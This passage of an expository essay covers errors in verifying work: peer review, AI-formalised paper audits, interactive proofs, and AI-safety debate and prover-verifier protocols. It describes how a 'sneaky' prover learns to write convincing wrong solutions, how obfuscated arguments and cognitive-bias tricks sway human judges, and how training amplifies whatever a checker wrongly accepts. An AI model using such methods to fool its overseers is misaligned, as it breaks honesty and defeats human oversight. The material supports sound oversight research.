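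The first error on the list concerned a claim that galaxy simulations match observations. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist whom Durrett asked to look at it, thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The AI's suggested correction relied heavily on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Torrey checked only a few of the 872 listed errors, so his review can't establish what share are real, but it shows that checking a report takes an expert some time whether or not the report is right.

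### Formal Papers

In December 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, released *Formal Papers*, a much larger check of the literature. It is a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI has rewritten in Lean. The AI, mostly the company's Gemini 4 model according to the records, wrote out each paper's definitions, theorems and proofs, and Lean's kernel checked the result. When the AI couldn't prove a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample, which the kernel could also check.

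According to Noles's *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, 1,109 of the collection's 27,939 papers (4.0%) have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1% for mathematics and 5.9% for computer science. miho's report on the Czech site Root.cz, *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, gives a smaller total of 25,031 papers and a similar share of refutations. About 75% of the papers have remarks on smaller matters, such as differences in wording.

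A "refuted" flag may mean that the AI mistranslated the theorem. Lean can refute a misstated version of a true theorem, such as Kevin Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026), the project warns that a discrepancy may come from an assumption the authors left implicit, a convention of their field or a translation error. An AI working from an old version of a paper can also refute a claim the authors have since corrected.

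The project's "megatheorems" add another risk. These are known results that nobody has yet proved in Lean in a form the project can use, so the AI adds them as axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. If the AI states one wrongly, the kernel may accept a "refutation" of a true theorem that depends on it. The project records which papers rely on which megatheorems, so a reader can check.

Other papers do contain a mistake, but one that their authors could repair. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) describes a paper on Bayesian learning that assumed a loss function always reaches its minimum. The AI gave a counterexample in which the loss keeps falling towards 0 but never reaches it. Several of the paper's theorems depended on the assumption. The AI added the missing condition and proved the corrected versions.

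The mathematician Noam Zeilberger found one of his own papers in the collection. The AI had found a faulty step in the proof of a correct lemma, along with an easy fix (Zeilberger, 2026). Zeilberger suspects that the referees read the passage a little too quickly because they believed the lemma, and he doesn't blame them. They made a false acceptance if the standard is that every step of a proof works, but not if it is that the theorems are true.

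The most serious possibility is that a published theorem is false. Miho gives two candidates from peer-reviewed venues. One is a paper in the proceedings of ICALP 2026, a computer science conference. The AI's report disputes three of its claims about a system of proof rules. According to the paper, an extra rule makes the system more powerful, but the AI argues that this rule already follows from the others. The report offers no repair. The other paper, on ergodic theory, appeared in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* in 2025. The AI constructed averages that should approach 1 according to the paper, but their real part stays at one half. The AI repaired this result by a different method and left other objections unresolved.

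Nobody knows how many of the 1,109 flags fall into each group, and the answer depends heavily on how often the AI mistranslates. Suppose the AI flags every paper with a false key result, along with some share of the rest by mistake. The 4.0% flag rate could then mean that about 3% of all papers have a false key result and the AI wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, in which case three-quarters of the flags are genuine. It could also mean that only about 1% of papers have a false key result and the AI wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones, which would make three-quarters of the flags mistakes.

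The 4.0% is therefore not an error rate for peer review. Many of the papers are also preprints that no referee had accepted. To get an error rate, experts would have to compare the Lean statements with the originals for a random sample of the peer-reviewed papers, flagged and unflagged. 新智元 notes that the records are tagged "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning that an AI agent reviewed the translation and nobody has yet contacted the authors.

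### Rejected papers

Wrongly rejected papers are harder to find than wrongly accepted ones, because they may never be published. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The three journals accepted 62, but 808 were eventually published somewhere. The journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to referees.

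Missing all 14 is only weak evidence of poor judgement, because the journals accepted so few papers. If they had picked 62 of the 808 at random, they would still have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Overall, the journals did better than chance. Papers that editors sent to referees later received more citations than those that editors rejected at once, and papers with lower scores from referees received fewer. Citations measure influence, and a wrong paper can be influential, so the study is better evidence about whether journals recognise important work than about whether they reject correct work.

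The 808 papers also show that a rejection often just sends a paper to another journal. Together, the journals form what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, because any one of them can publish the paper. If each journal independently accepts a certain wrong paper with probability 30%, and its authors try up to five journals, the probability that it gets published is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Resubmission therefore makes the literature as a whole more complete but less sound than any single journal.

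### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26% of the total. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

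When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with more than five times as many papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report this result in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* and estimate that rerunning the process would again change about half of the list of accepted papers.

If each paper either deserved a place at the conference or did not, one committee was wrong in each disagreement. The committees gave 332 verdicts in 2014, so at least 43 of those verdicts, or 13%, were mistakes. But the disagreements don't show whether the mistakes were false acceptances or false rejections. The table shows two opposite explanations that both fit the 2014 results, assuming the committees made errors independently and at equal rates.

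| If both committees were | Papers that deserved a place | a | b | Papers that both committees got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 86 | 0% | 49% | 21 false rejections |
| Complete | 17 | 18% | 0% | 5 false acceptances |

If the committees were sound, they accepted only deserving papers but rejected about half of the deserving ones. If they were complete, they accepted every deserving paper and about a sixth of the others. Many mixtures of the two errors would fit the results equally well. Agreement between the committees can't show which errors they made either, since in both cases they agree on some wrong verdicts.

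There may also be no single correct standard for judging papers. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective differences between reviewers. Two committees that value different things can disagree about a paper without either misjudging it. Citations can serve as a partial standard. Among the rejected papers, those with higher scores went on to receive more citations, but among the accepted papers, scores did not predict citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

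Referees seem to agree more when they judge only whether a proof works. In the second batch of First Proof, a test of AI systems on ten mathematical research problems, two or three referees judged each submission. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces their recommendations. On a problem in lattice theory, all three referees passed the proofs from UCLA and OpenAI and rejected Princeton's. On a problem in computability theory, some referees called a proof flawless where others asked for minor corrections, but they all agreed on whether it passed. Two problems are a small sample, and referees who agree can all have missed the same gap.

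### The Kepler conjecture

Referees who can neither find an error nor rule one out have no obvious verdict. The best-known case is the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof that reduced the problem to a long but finite list of arrangements and used a computer to rule out each one that might have been denser. The submission contained about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs, data and results.

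The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. They ran a seminar on it, checked many of its parts and found no serious error. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the proof because they had "run out of energy". The journal published the theoretical part in 2005, and the full argument appeared elsewhere in 2006.

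The panel honestly reported that it was 99% certain, but a mathematician who wants to build on a theorem needs to know what the remaining doubt is about. More reading could not remove that doubt, because no person can follow that many calculations by hand. Hales therefore started a project in 2003 to write a formal proof. The team used the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, finished in August 2014 and published the result in 2017 as *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

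The formal proof confirmed the conjecture, but it did not show that the 1998 manuscript was right in every detail, because the team had reorganised the argument and corrected errors in the original. The referees had been right to believe the claim without certifying the text.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI announced an AI-written Lean proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. When a committee of experts examined the work in 2026, the machine had already done the kind of calculations that defeated the Kepler panel, and the committee had to determine what those calculations proved.

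*Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, a physics institute in California, announced that David Gross would chair the group. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the Millennium Prizes, so the committee knew the standard the theorem had to meet.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee's check of the proof in a series of statements. On 3 November the committee was checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statement matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and whether the formal proof agreed with the informal one. By 25 November it had finished checking OpenAI's first submission. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of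 its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

If the committee had relied on OpenAI's own test, it would have accepted a correct result for an inadequate reason. The kernel could not have detected this, because the weaker theorem also had a valid proof. The committee closed the specification gap by asking what else would have to be true if the object really were Yang–Mills theory.

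It also found that the work did not properly acknowledge the earlier research its construction builds on. Giving fair credit is a separate standard from correctness, so a journal that applies both may send back a paper whose theorem nobody disputes. Someone who sees only the decision could mistake it for doubt about the proof.

The committee kept the proof private while it worked, which was controversial. Douglas and colleagues defend a short delay because it lets a result appear together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They note that the preprint site arXiv also holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them. But they think the group that applies such a policy shouldn't set it. They want physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably run by a professional society.

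### "Cannot tell"

An expert who can't decide can say so, but a journal has to publish a paper or not. The rule it uses for undecided cases can change its error rates more than the experts' skill does. Suppose a panel judges 50 right papers and 50 wrong ones, with these results:

| Panel's verdict | Right papers | Wrong papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 35 | 5 |
| Reject | 5 | 30 |
| Cannot tell | 10 | 15 |

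If the journal rejects the undecided papers, its false-acceptance rate is 10% and its false-rejection rate is 30%. If it accepts them, the rates are 40% and 10%. The panel's judgments are the same in both cases, so anyone who quotes an error rate for the panel needs to say how they counted the undecided papers.

Journals mostly treat doubt about a proof as a reason to reject it or ask for another draft, which leaves the author to resolve the doubt. This works when the author can write a clearer proof, but not when there is too much to check, as with the Kepler conjecture. The *Annals* compromised by publishing only the theoretical part, but a reader who saw the paper in a leading journal could easily have assumed that the whole proof had been certified.

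Public audits also often reject work that they could not verify. In July 2026 an American research-auditing company used AI agents to repeat the experiments in 92 papers presented at ICML, another machine learning conference. As 程 reports, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the papers, and the article describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce. Some of the 58 contained plain contradictions. One described its method as training 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Others lacked a file, depended on software that no longer worked together, or used a model that its owner had taken offline. In those cases the audit found no evidence that the results were wrong.

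On 25 November the Yang–Mills committee made the third verdict public. It released all the remaining material that OpenAI had given it, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about. It said that the release was not an endorsement and that its assessments would follow. Other researchers can then start checking at once without guessing what the committee thinks. But the label only helps while people repeat it, and readers may trust a proof that circulates under the names of five eminent physicists even though none of them has endorsed it.

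"Cannot tell" will probably become more common as AI systems produce more work than experts can read. Douglas and colleagues have received several other submissions on Yang–Mills theory and say they can't promise to review each one. DeMillo and Lipton expect the same problem across mathematics. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and they argue that there is too little human attention to separate the valuable ones from the rest. A manuscript that nobody reads is in effect rejected, even if it is right, unless people start using it because nobody has objected, in which case it is in effect accepted.

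## Interactive proofs and debate: when the prover is stronger than the judge

A judge who can't follow all of a long argument can still question its author and check the answers. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s as interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a judge who has very little. The judge doesn't trust the prover, and may toss coins to decide what to ask. The theory gives exact limits on how sound and how complete such a judge can be, and researchers have used it to design ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

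### The two conditions

An interactive proof has to meet two conditions, which Fürer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989), in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems*, state with these thresholds:

- Completeness: some prover convinces the judge of each true claim with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: no prover convinces the judge of any false claim with probability above 1/3.

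The probabilities here come from the judge's coin flips. The rates a and b in the earlier formulas were averages over the work that arrived, so they could change when the producer changed. The limits here hold for each claim separately, so a prover cannot exceed them by picking the false claims that are hardest to catch.

Completeness also requires only one prover that can convince the judge of true claims, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one that lies with unlimited skill. An experimenter can therefore demonstrate completeness on a set of claims with a single good prover. But even many failed attempts to fool the judge can't demonstrate soundness, because the next prover may find a trick that the others missed.

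The figures 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary, because a judge can make both error probabilities as small as needed by repeating the exchange and following the majority result.

### Telling two networks apart

*Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) illustrates the idea with two networks of points and lines. The networks are isomorphic, or effectively the same, if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show this by supplying the relabelling. Showing that the networks differ seems much harder, because the prover would have to rule out every relabelling, and for 100 points the number of relabellings has 158 digits.

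Take a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles. Each has six points and six lines, and every point touches two lines. To check a prover's claim that they differ, the judge does the following:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. It shuffles the labels of that network's points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the network it came from.
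4. The judge accepts if the prover is right.

If the networks differ, a strong enough prover always recognises the shuffled copy, so the protocol is perfectly complete. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the copy carries no information about the coin and any prover is right half the time. A lying prover's chance of passing every round therefore halves with each added round, falling to 1/1,024 after ten rounds and below one in a million after twenty.

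The judge has to hide the coin, since a prover who saw it would repeat the result. Attackers beat several primality tests in much the same way, by predicting the program's random choices.

When Goldreich wrote, nobody knew of a short written certificate that works for every pair of different networks. A judge who asks questions and tosses coins may therefore be able to check claims that a reader of written proofs can't.

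### Checking a sum too long to add up

Interactive proofs also work for many problems that aren't about networks. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that they exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited.

The method turns a logical claim into a claim about a huge sum, which the judge then checks. As a small example, suppose the judge wants the total of 2x + xy over all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The right total is 5, but a dishonest prover claims 7. The judge asks the prover to sum over y only, which leaves a formula in x. The honest answer is 5x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. To match its claim, the dishonest prover has to send a different formula, such as 5x + 1, whose values add up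 to 7.

The judge then picks a random number for x, say 10, and asks the prover to justify the value there, which is 51 by the false formula. The true value is 50, so the prover must now defend another false claim. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the prover escapes only if the judge picks the point where they meet. Once every variable has a number, the judge calculates the expression's value and compares it with the prover's final claim. An honest prover passes every check. Each round removes one variable, so a sum with 2^100 terms takes only 100 rounds.

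### Why completeness can be perfect and soundness can't

Both protocols are perfectly complete, so their only possible error is accepting a false claim. Fürer and colleagues proved that every interactive proof can be converted to this form. But perfectly sound interactive proofs, which never accept a false claim, exist only for problems in NP, the class in which every true claim has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly.

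If a judge is perfectly sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim whatever the prover says and however the coins land, the prover can replace the conversation with a certificate. The certificate is a record of every message and coin toss in one conversation where the judge accepts the claim. Anyone can replay this record to check that the judge's questions follow from its tosses and that its rules lead it to accept. Every true claim has such a record because some prover convinces the judge at least two-thirds of the time, and perfect soundness ensures that no false claim has one.

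A record of the network protocol convinces only a reader who trusts that the coin was fair and hidden from the prover, so it is not a certificate. Even when the two networks are the same, half of the possible conversations end in acceptance, and a later reader can't tell whether the prover knew the answer or guessed it.

The construction for perfect completeness starts from a protocol in which the judge openly sends its coin tosses and nothing else. Every interactive proof has a version like this. Suppose that each run uses 20 tosses and that the judge errs with probability at most 1% on any claim. Before the judge tosses any coins, the prover names 20 patterns, each listing which of the 20 coins to turn over. The judge tosses the coins once, and the two carry out 20 runs side by side, each applying a different pattern to the same tosses. The judge accepts if the prover wins any run.

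If the claim is true, the prover can choose patterns so that no sequence of tosses makes it lose all 20 games. Suppose it chose the patterns at random. The probability that a given sequence would make it lose all 20 games is at most 0.01^20. There are 2^20 sequences, so the probability that at least one of them would do so is at most 0.02^20, or about 10^−34. Almost every choice of patterns therefore works, and a prover with unlimited power can find one and always win at least one game.

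If the claim is false, the prover has at most a 1% chance of winning each game, because it named the patterns before it saw the tosses. Its chance of winning at least one of the 20 games is at most 20 × 1% = 20%, even if it coordinates its answers across the games.

The false-rejection rate has fallen from 1% to zero, while the false-acceptance rate may have risen from 1% to 20%. The change is worthwhile because the judge can run the new protocol five times and accept only if every run accepts. This lowers the false-acceptance rate to 0.03% without rejecting any true claims. With ordinary checkers, requiring several acceptances means rejecting some correct work.

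No such trick removes the false acceptances, because the trick relies on the prover to choose good patterns, and a prover with a false claim is working against the judge.

### What this means for human judges

Under the theorem, a judge can still be perfectly sound, as a proof kernel is meant to be, by demanding a certificate for every claim. That judge must then reject true claims that come without one. A judge has to choose between risking accepting a false claim and rejecting true ones only when it wants to check claims that have no short certificates.

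Repetition also helps much less when the judge is a person. The errors in an interactive proof come from fresh coin tosses, so a second run gives another chance to catch a lying prover. A person who misses a subtle fallacy once will probably miss it again, and a prover who has found that blind spot can exploit it every time. A person who is right two-thirds of the time meets the definition above only if that holds for each claim and against every prover.

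Applying the proof of Shamir's theorem to human judgment raises another problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that the classical results need a complete mathematical description of the computation the judge is checking. The sum protocol, for instance, needs a formula that the judge can put a number like 10 into. Nobody can write down such a formula for a lawyer's opinion of a contract, so the judge can only ask the lawyer.

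Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. A judge who doesn't know which clauses might be bad may have to ask the lawyer about all 1,000. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can efficiently handle every computation of this kind.

### Adding an opponent

If a second AI system pointed out the bad clause, the lawyer would have to read only that clause. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss.

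A debate is complete if the side defending a right answer has a strategy that beats any opponent. It is sound if the opponent of a wrong answer has a strategy that beats any defence. Soundness depends only on the judge in an interactive proof, but in a debate it also depends on an opponent who can find the flaw and wants to.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose one debater claims there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. It has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. After about ten halvings a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds one round.

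Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE before a judge who tosses no coins and makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem of Fürer and colleagues because that theorem covers a single prover. The record of a won debate is not a certificate, since the opponent may have overlooked a better reply. The result still holds when some steps are questions for a person to answer, which is why debate appealed to people working on AI oversight.

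Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. Real debates depend on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They ran a small test on images of handwritten digits, in which two agents revealed pixels to a program that had to recognise the digit. With six pixels, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the agents couldn't fake a pixel, so the result is a poor guide to debates in which they can misdescribe the evidence.

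### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range from 2 to its square root into intervals, and says of each interval that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the statements about intervals is false, and the honest debater can't tell which.

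Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument. They don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and discount the argument. But they met the same problem when people debated physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could produce such arguments with a simple recipe. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 1,024. The argument almost certainly contains a false step, even though each step looks reasonable.

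In mathematics, Simpson's counterexample to a theorem claimed by Voevodsky and Kapranov implied that their proof had a flaw but did not show where it was.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20. The judge finds the false step 2% of the time. A judge who accepts whenever the checked steps are correct will accept 98% of these flawed arguments, so soundness fails. The judge could instead reject any long argument when the opponent insists it has a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say that about a correct argument too, so the judge would reject every correct argument of this length and completeness would fail.

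Under any compromise between the two rules, an acceptance is almost no evidence that the work is right. If the judge rejects a share s of the arguments that survive the check, the false-rejection rate b is s and the false-acceptance rate a is 0.98(1 − s). An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − b)/a, which is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, for every s below 1.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose it if it were wrong. The argument must be either short enough for the search to find a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws would make it fail. They think many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident but unable to spell out the reasons in steps a layperson can check, because the confidence rests partly on experience. In *FindTheFlaws*,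 Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that training by debate could then reward the answer that is easiest to defend over the one the model rates most likely to be correct. In such cases the judge rejects right answers even when nobody is trying to obfuscate.

### Protocols for debaters with limited power

Later debate protocols are meant to work for debaters with limited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For example, a programmer defending a large software change would have to document how and why every piece of it works.

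Requiring the AI to write out its full argument protects soundness, because any flaw must appear somewhere in the text. Completeness then depends on every right answer having a full argument short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may fail. An argument that a person can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

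*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that examine only a small part of the argument, but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. A prover gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims. An estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a person judges what is left. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one.

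Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Nine of the ten are true, so the estimator's 90% correctly reflects the uncertainty about each subclaim, and the prover's average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

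A dishonest estimator can use the same reply against an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, but the estimator insists that exactly one is false. It again gives each a 90% chance of being true, and can claim that the conclusion, which needs all ten, is certainly wrong. The prover gains only 0.1 points by exposing one of these estimates, and if the estimator spreads its lie over several levels of subclaims, the error in each estimate becomes even smaller.

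Brown-Cohen and colleagues protect honest provers by assuming that arguments are stable. An argument has stability ρ if an error of at most ε in each subclaim's probability changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. An argument whose ten steps must all be true has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find it works has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

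In a debate with d levels below the original question, an honest prover's average score is at least 1/ρ^(d + 1). With five levels, this minimum is about 1/4,000 for ρ = 4 and 1/1,000,000 for ρ = 10. Training a model on the smaller reward would take an impractical number of debates, so the designer has to limit ρ. A right answer then loses if every argument for it exceeds that limit.

Completeness also requires the prover to know the answer to every subclaim it uses. Soundness needs neither assumption, so an honest estimator can still beat a wrong argument that is unstable or obfuscated. But the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims at each step. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong verdict on any particular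 one.

The proof of this theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists by describing a procedure that would build one, but nobody can run that procedure because it has to consult the true answers. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training finds such an estimator. A July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

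Prover–estimator debate therefore shifts the problem of obfuscated arguments from soundness to completeness rather than removing it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether honest or dishonest, because it can't distinguish the two. This is an obvious problem for mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the debate for looser ones, such as conclusions from many noisy experiments.

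### Doing without the opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which has to be truthful. They return to a single prover and assume the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the human answers changes. The prover runs the computation and commits to a record of the answers, and the judge spot-checks the record.

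Suppose the result depends on 10,000 human judgments and would stay the same if up to 5% of them changed. A prover who wants a false result has to falsify more than 5%, and 60 random checks would miss every false judgment less than 5% of the time. If changing one judgment could reverse the result, the prover would need to falsify only that one, and 60 random checks would miss it 99.4% of the time. The real protocols also use interactive proofs to check that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

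Robustness resembles stability, but it protects soundness rather than completeness. An honest prover may lose a prover–estimator debate if the argument is less stable than the designers assumed, whereas a dishonest prover may win in the single-prover protocol if the computation is less robust than Chen and colleagues assume. Someone unsure whether the assumption holds therefore runs a greater risk of false acceptance with the single-prover protocol.

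| Protocol | What it assumes | What can fail otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between unlimited debaters | The honest side can always find the best reply | Both properties |
| Doubly efficient debate | Right answers have full arguments short enough to write out | Completeness |
| Prover–estimator debate | The prover has a stable argument and knows all its subclaims | Completeness |
| Prover–estimator debate | The estimator has enough extra computing power | Soundness |
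| Single prover with spot checks | A small share of wrong human answers can't change the result | Soundness |

All of these protocols treat the person's answer to the last question as correct. If people consistently make the same mistake on some kind of question, a prover can steer the exchange towards questions of that kind.

### Experiments with weaker judges

A prover–verifier game trains a weaker judge together with the models that try to convince it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model on school mathematics problems. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. During training, the helpful prover became more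 accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions in limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Insofar as the helpful prover's solutions were right and the sneaky prover's wrong, false rejections fell and false acceptances rose. This is good for a developer who can be sure of deploying the helpful prover, but less reassuring if a model might behave like the sneaky one, because training also made wrong solutions more convincing. Recchia and colleagues note that training for clearer solutions led to modestly lower accuracy than training for right answers alone.

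Critics can also help judges. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which people who saw an AI model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. This is evidence about false acceptances. Measuring false rejections would also require counting how often the criticisms led people to reject good summaries.

Recchia and colleagues argue that most experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real flaw. A judge who rejects a wrong proof for a bad reason may reject a right proof for the same reason. To test for this, they collected right and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. One part consists of arguments that correctly conclude a program is wrong but misidentify the fault.

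Even for plain verdicts, a single score can hide both error rates. The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* plots F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the models' verdicts. If half of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything gets an F1 score of 67% with a false-acceptance rate of 100%.

In the newest experiment with human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone can sway a debate. They had AI models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories, and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards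 the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The analysis estimates a single shift for both sides, so it doesn't give separate error rates. When the side accusing the innocent suspect uses the tricks, the shift produces more false acceptances. When the other side uses them, the judge is right more often, but for a bad reason. None of the four kinds of trick had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect of a typical attempt may be smaller than the measured shift. But training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work, because it would reward any trick that sways the judge.

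## The argument that accepting wrong work is the worse error

Training can reward a successful trick whenever a checker's verdicts shape the model that produces the work, not only in debates. This is the basis of the main argument that false acceptances are worse than false rejections. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers train or select capable AI models according to what a checker accepts.
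2. This process finds false acceptances and multiplies them, whereas a model can learn to work around false rejections.
3. People act on accepted work, and an overseer less capable than the model may not notice an error later.
4. Rejected right work gets another chance, because someone can resubmit it or check it another way.

### What training rewards

In training on verifiable rewards, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The calculation doesn't depend on whether an attempt is right, so the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note. Resampling until an attempt passes also selects by the checker's verdict, but unlike training, it doesn't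 change what the model will produce next.

Other things besides reward also shape a model, though. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other families of models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training may have strengthened the model's existing useful habits, or the model may have been exposed to the test problems before.

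Training also can't reward behaviour that never occurs. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO with equations in which a kind of answer that starts at zero probability stays there. A checker's false acceptances therefore affect training only if the model sometimes produces the wrong work that the checker accepts. This protects weak models more than capable ones, since a weak model may be unable to produce an answer that the checker wrongly accepts.

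### Why the two errors look symmetric

Suppose a share p of the attempts in a group are right, and the checker errs at random, accepting each wrong attempt with probability a and rejecting each right one with probability b. A right attempt earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the group's average reward is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. Subtracting this average gives the training signal:

- Right attempts: (1 − p)(1 − a − b)
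- Wrong attempts: −p(1 − a − b)

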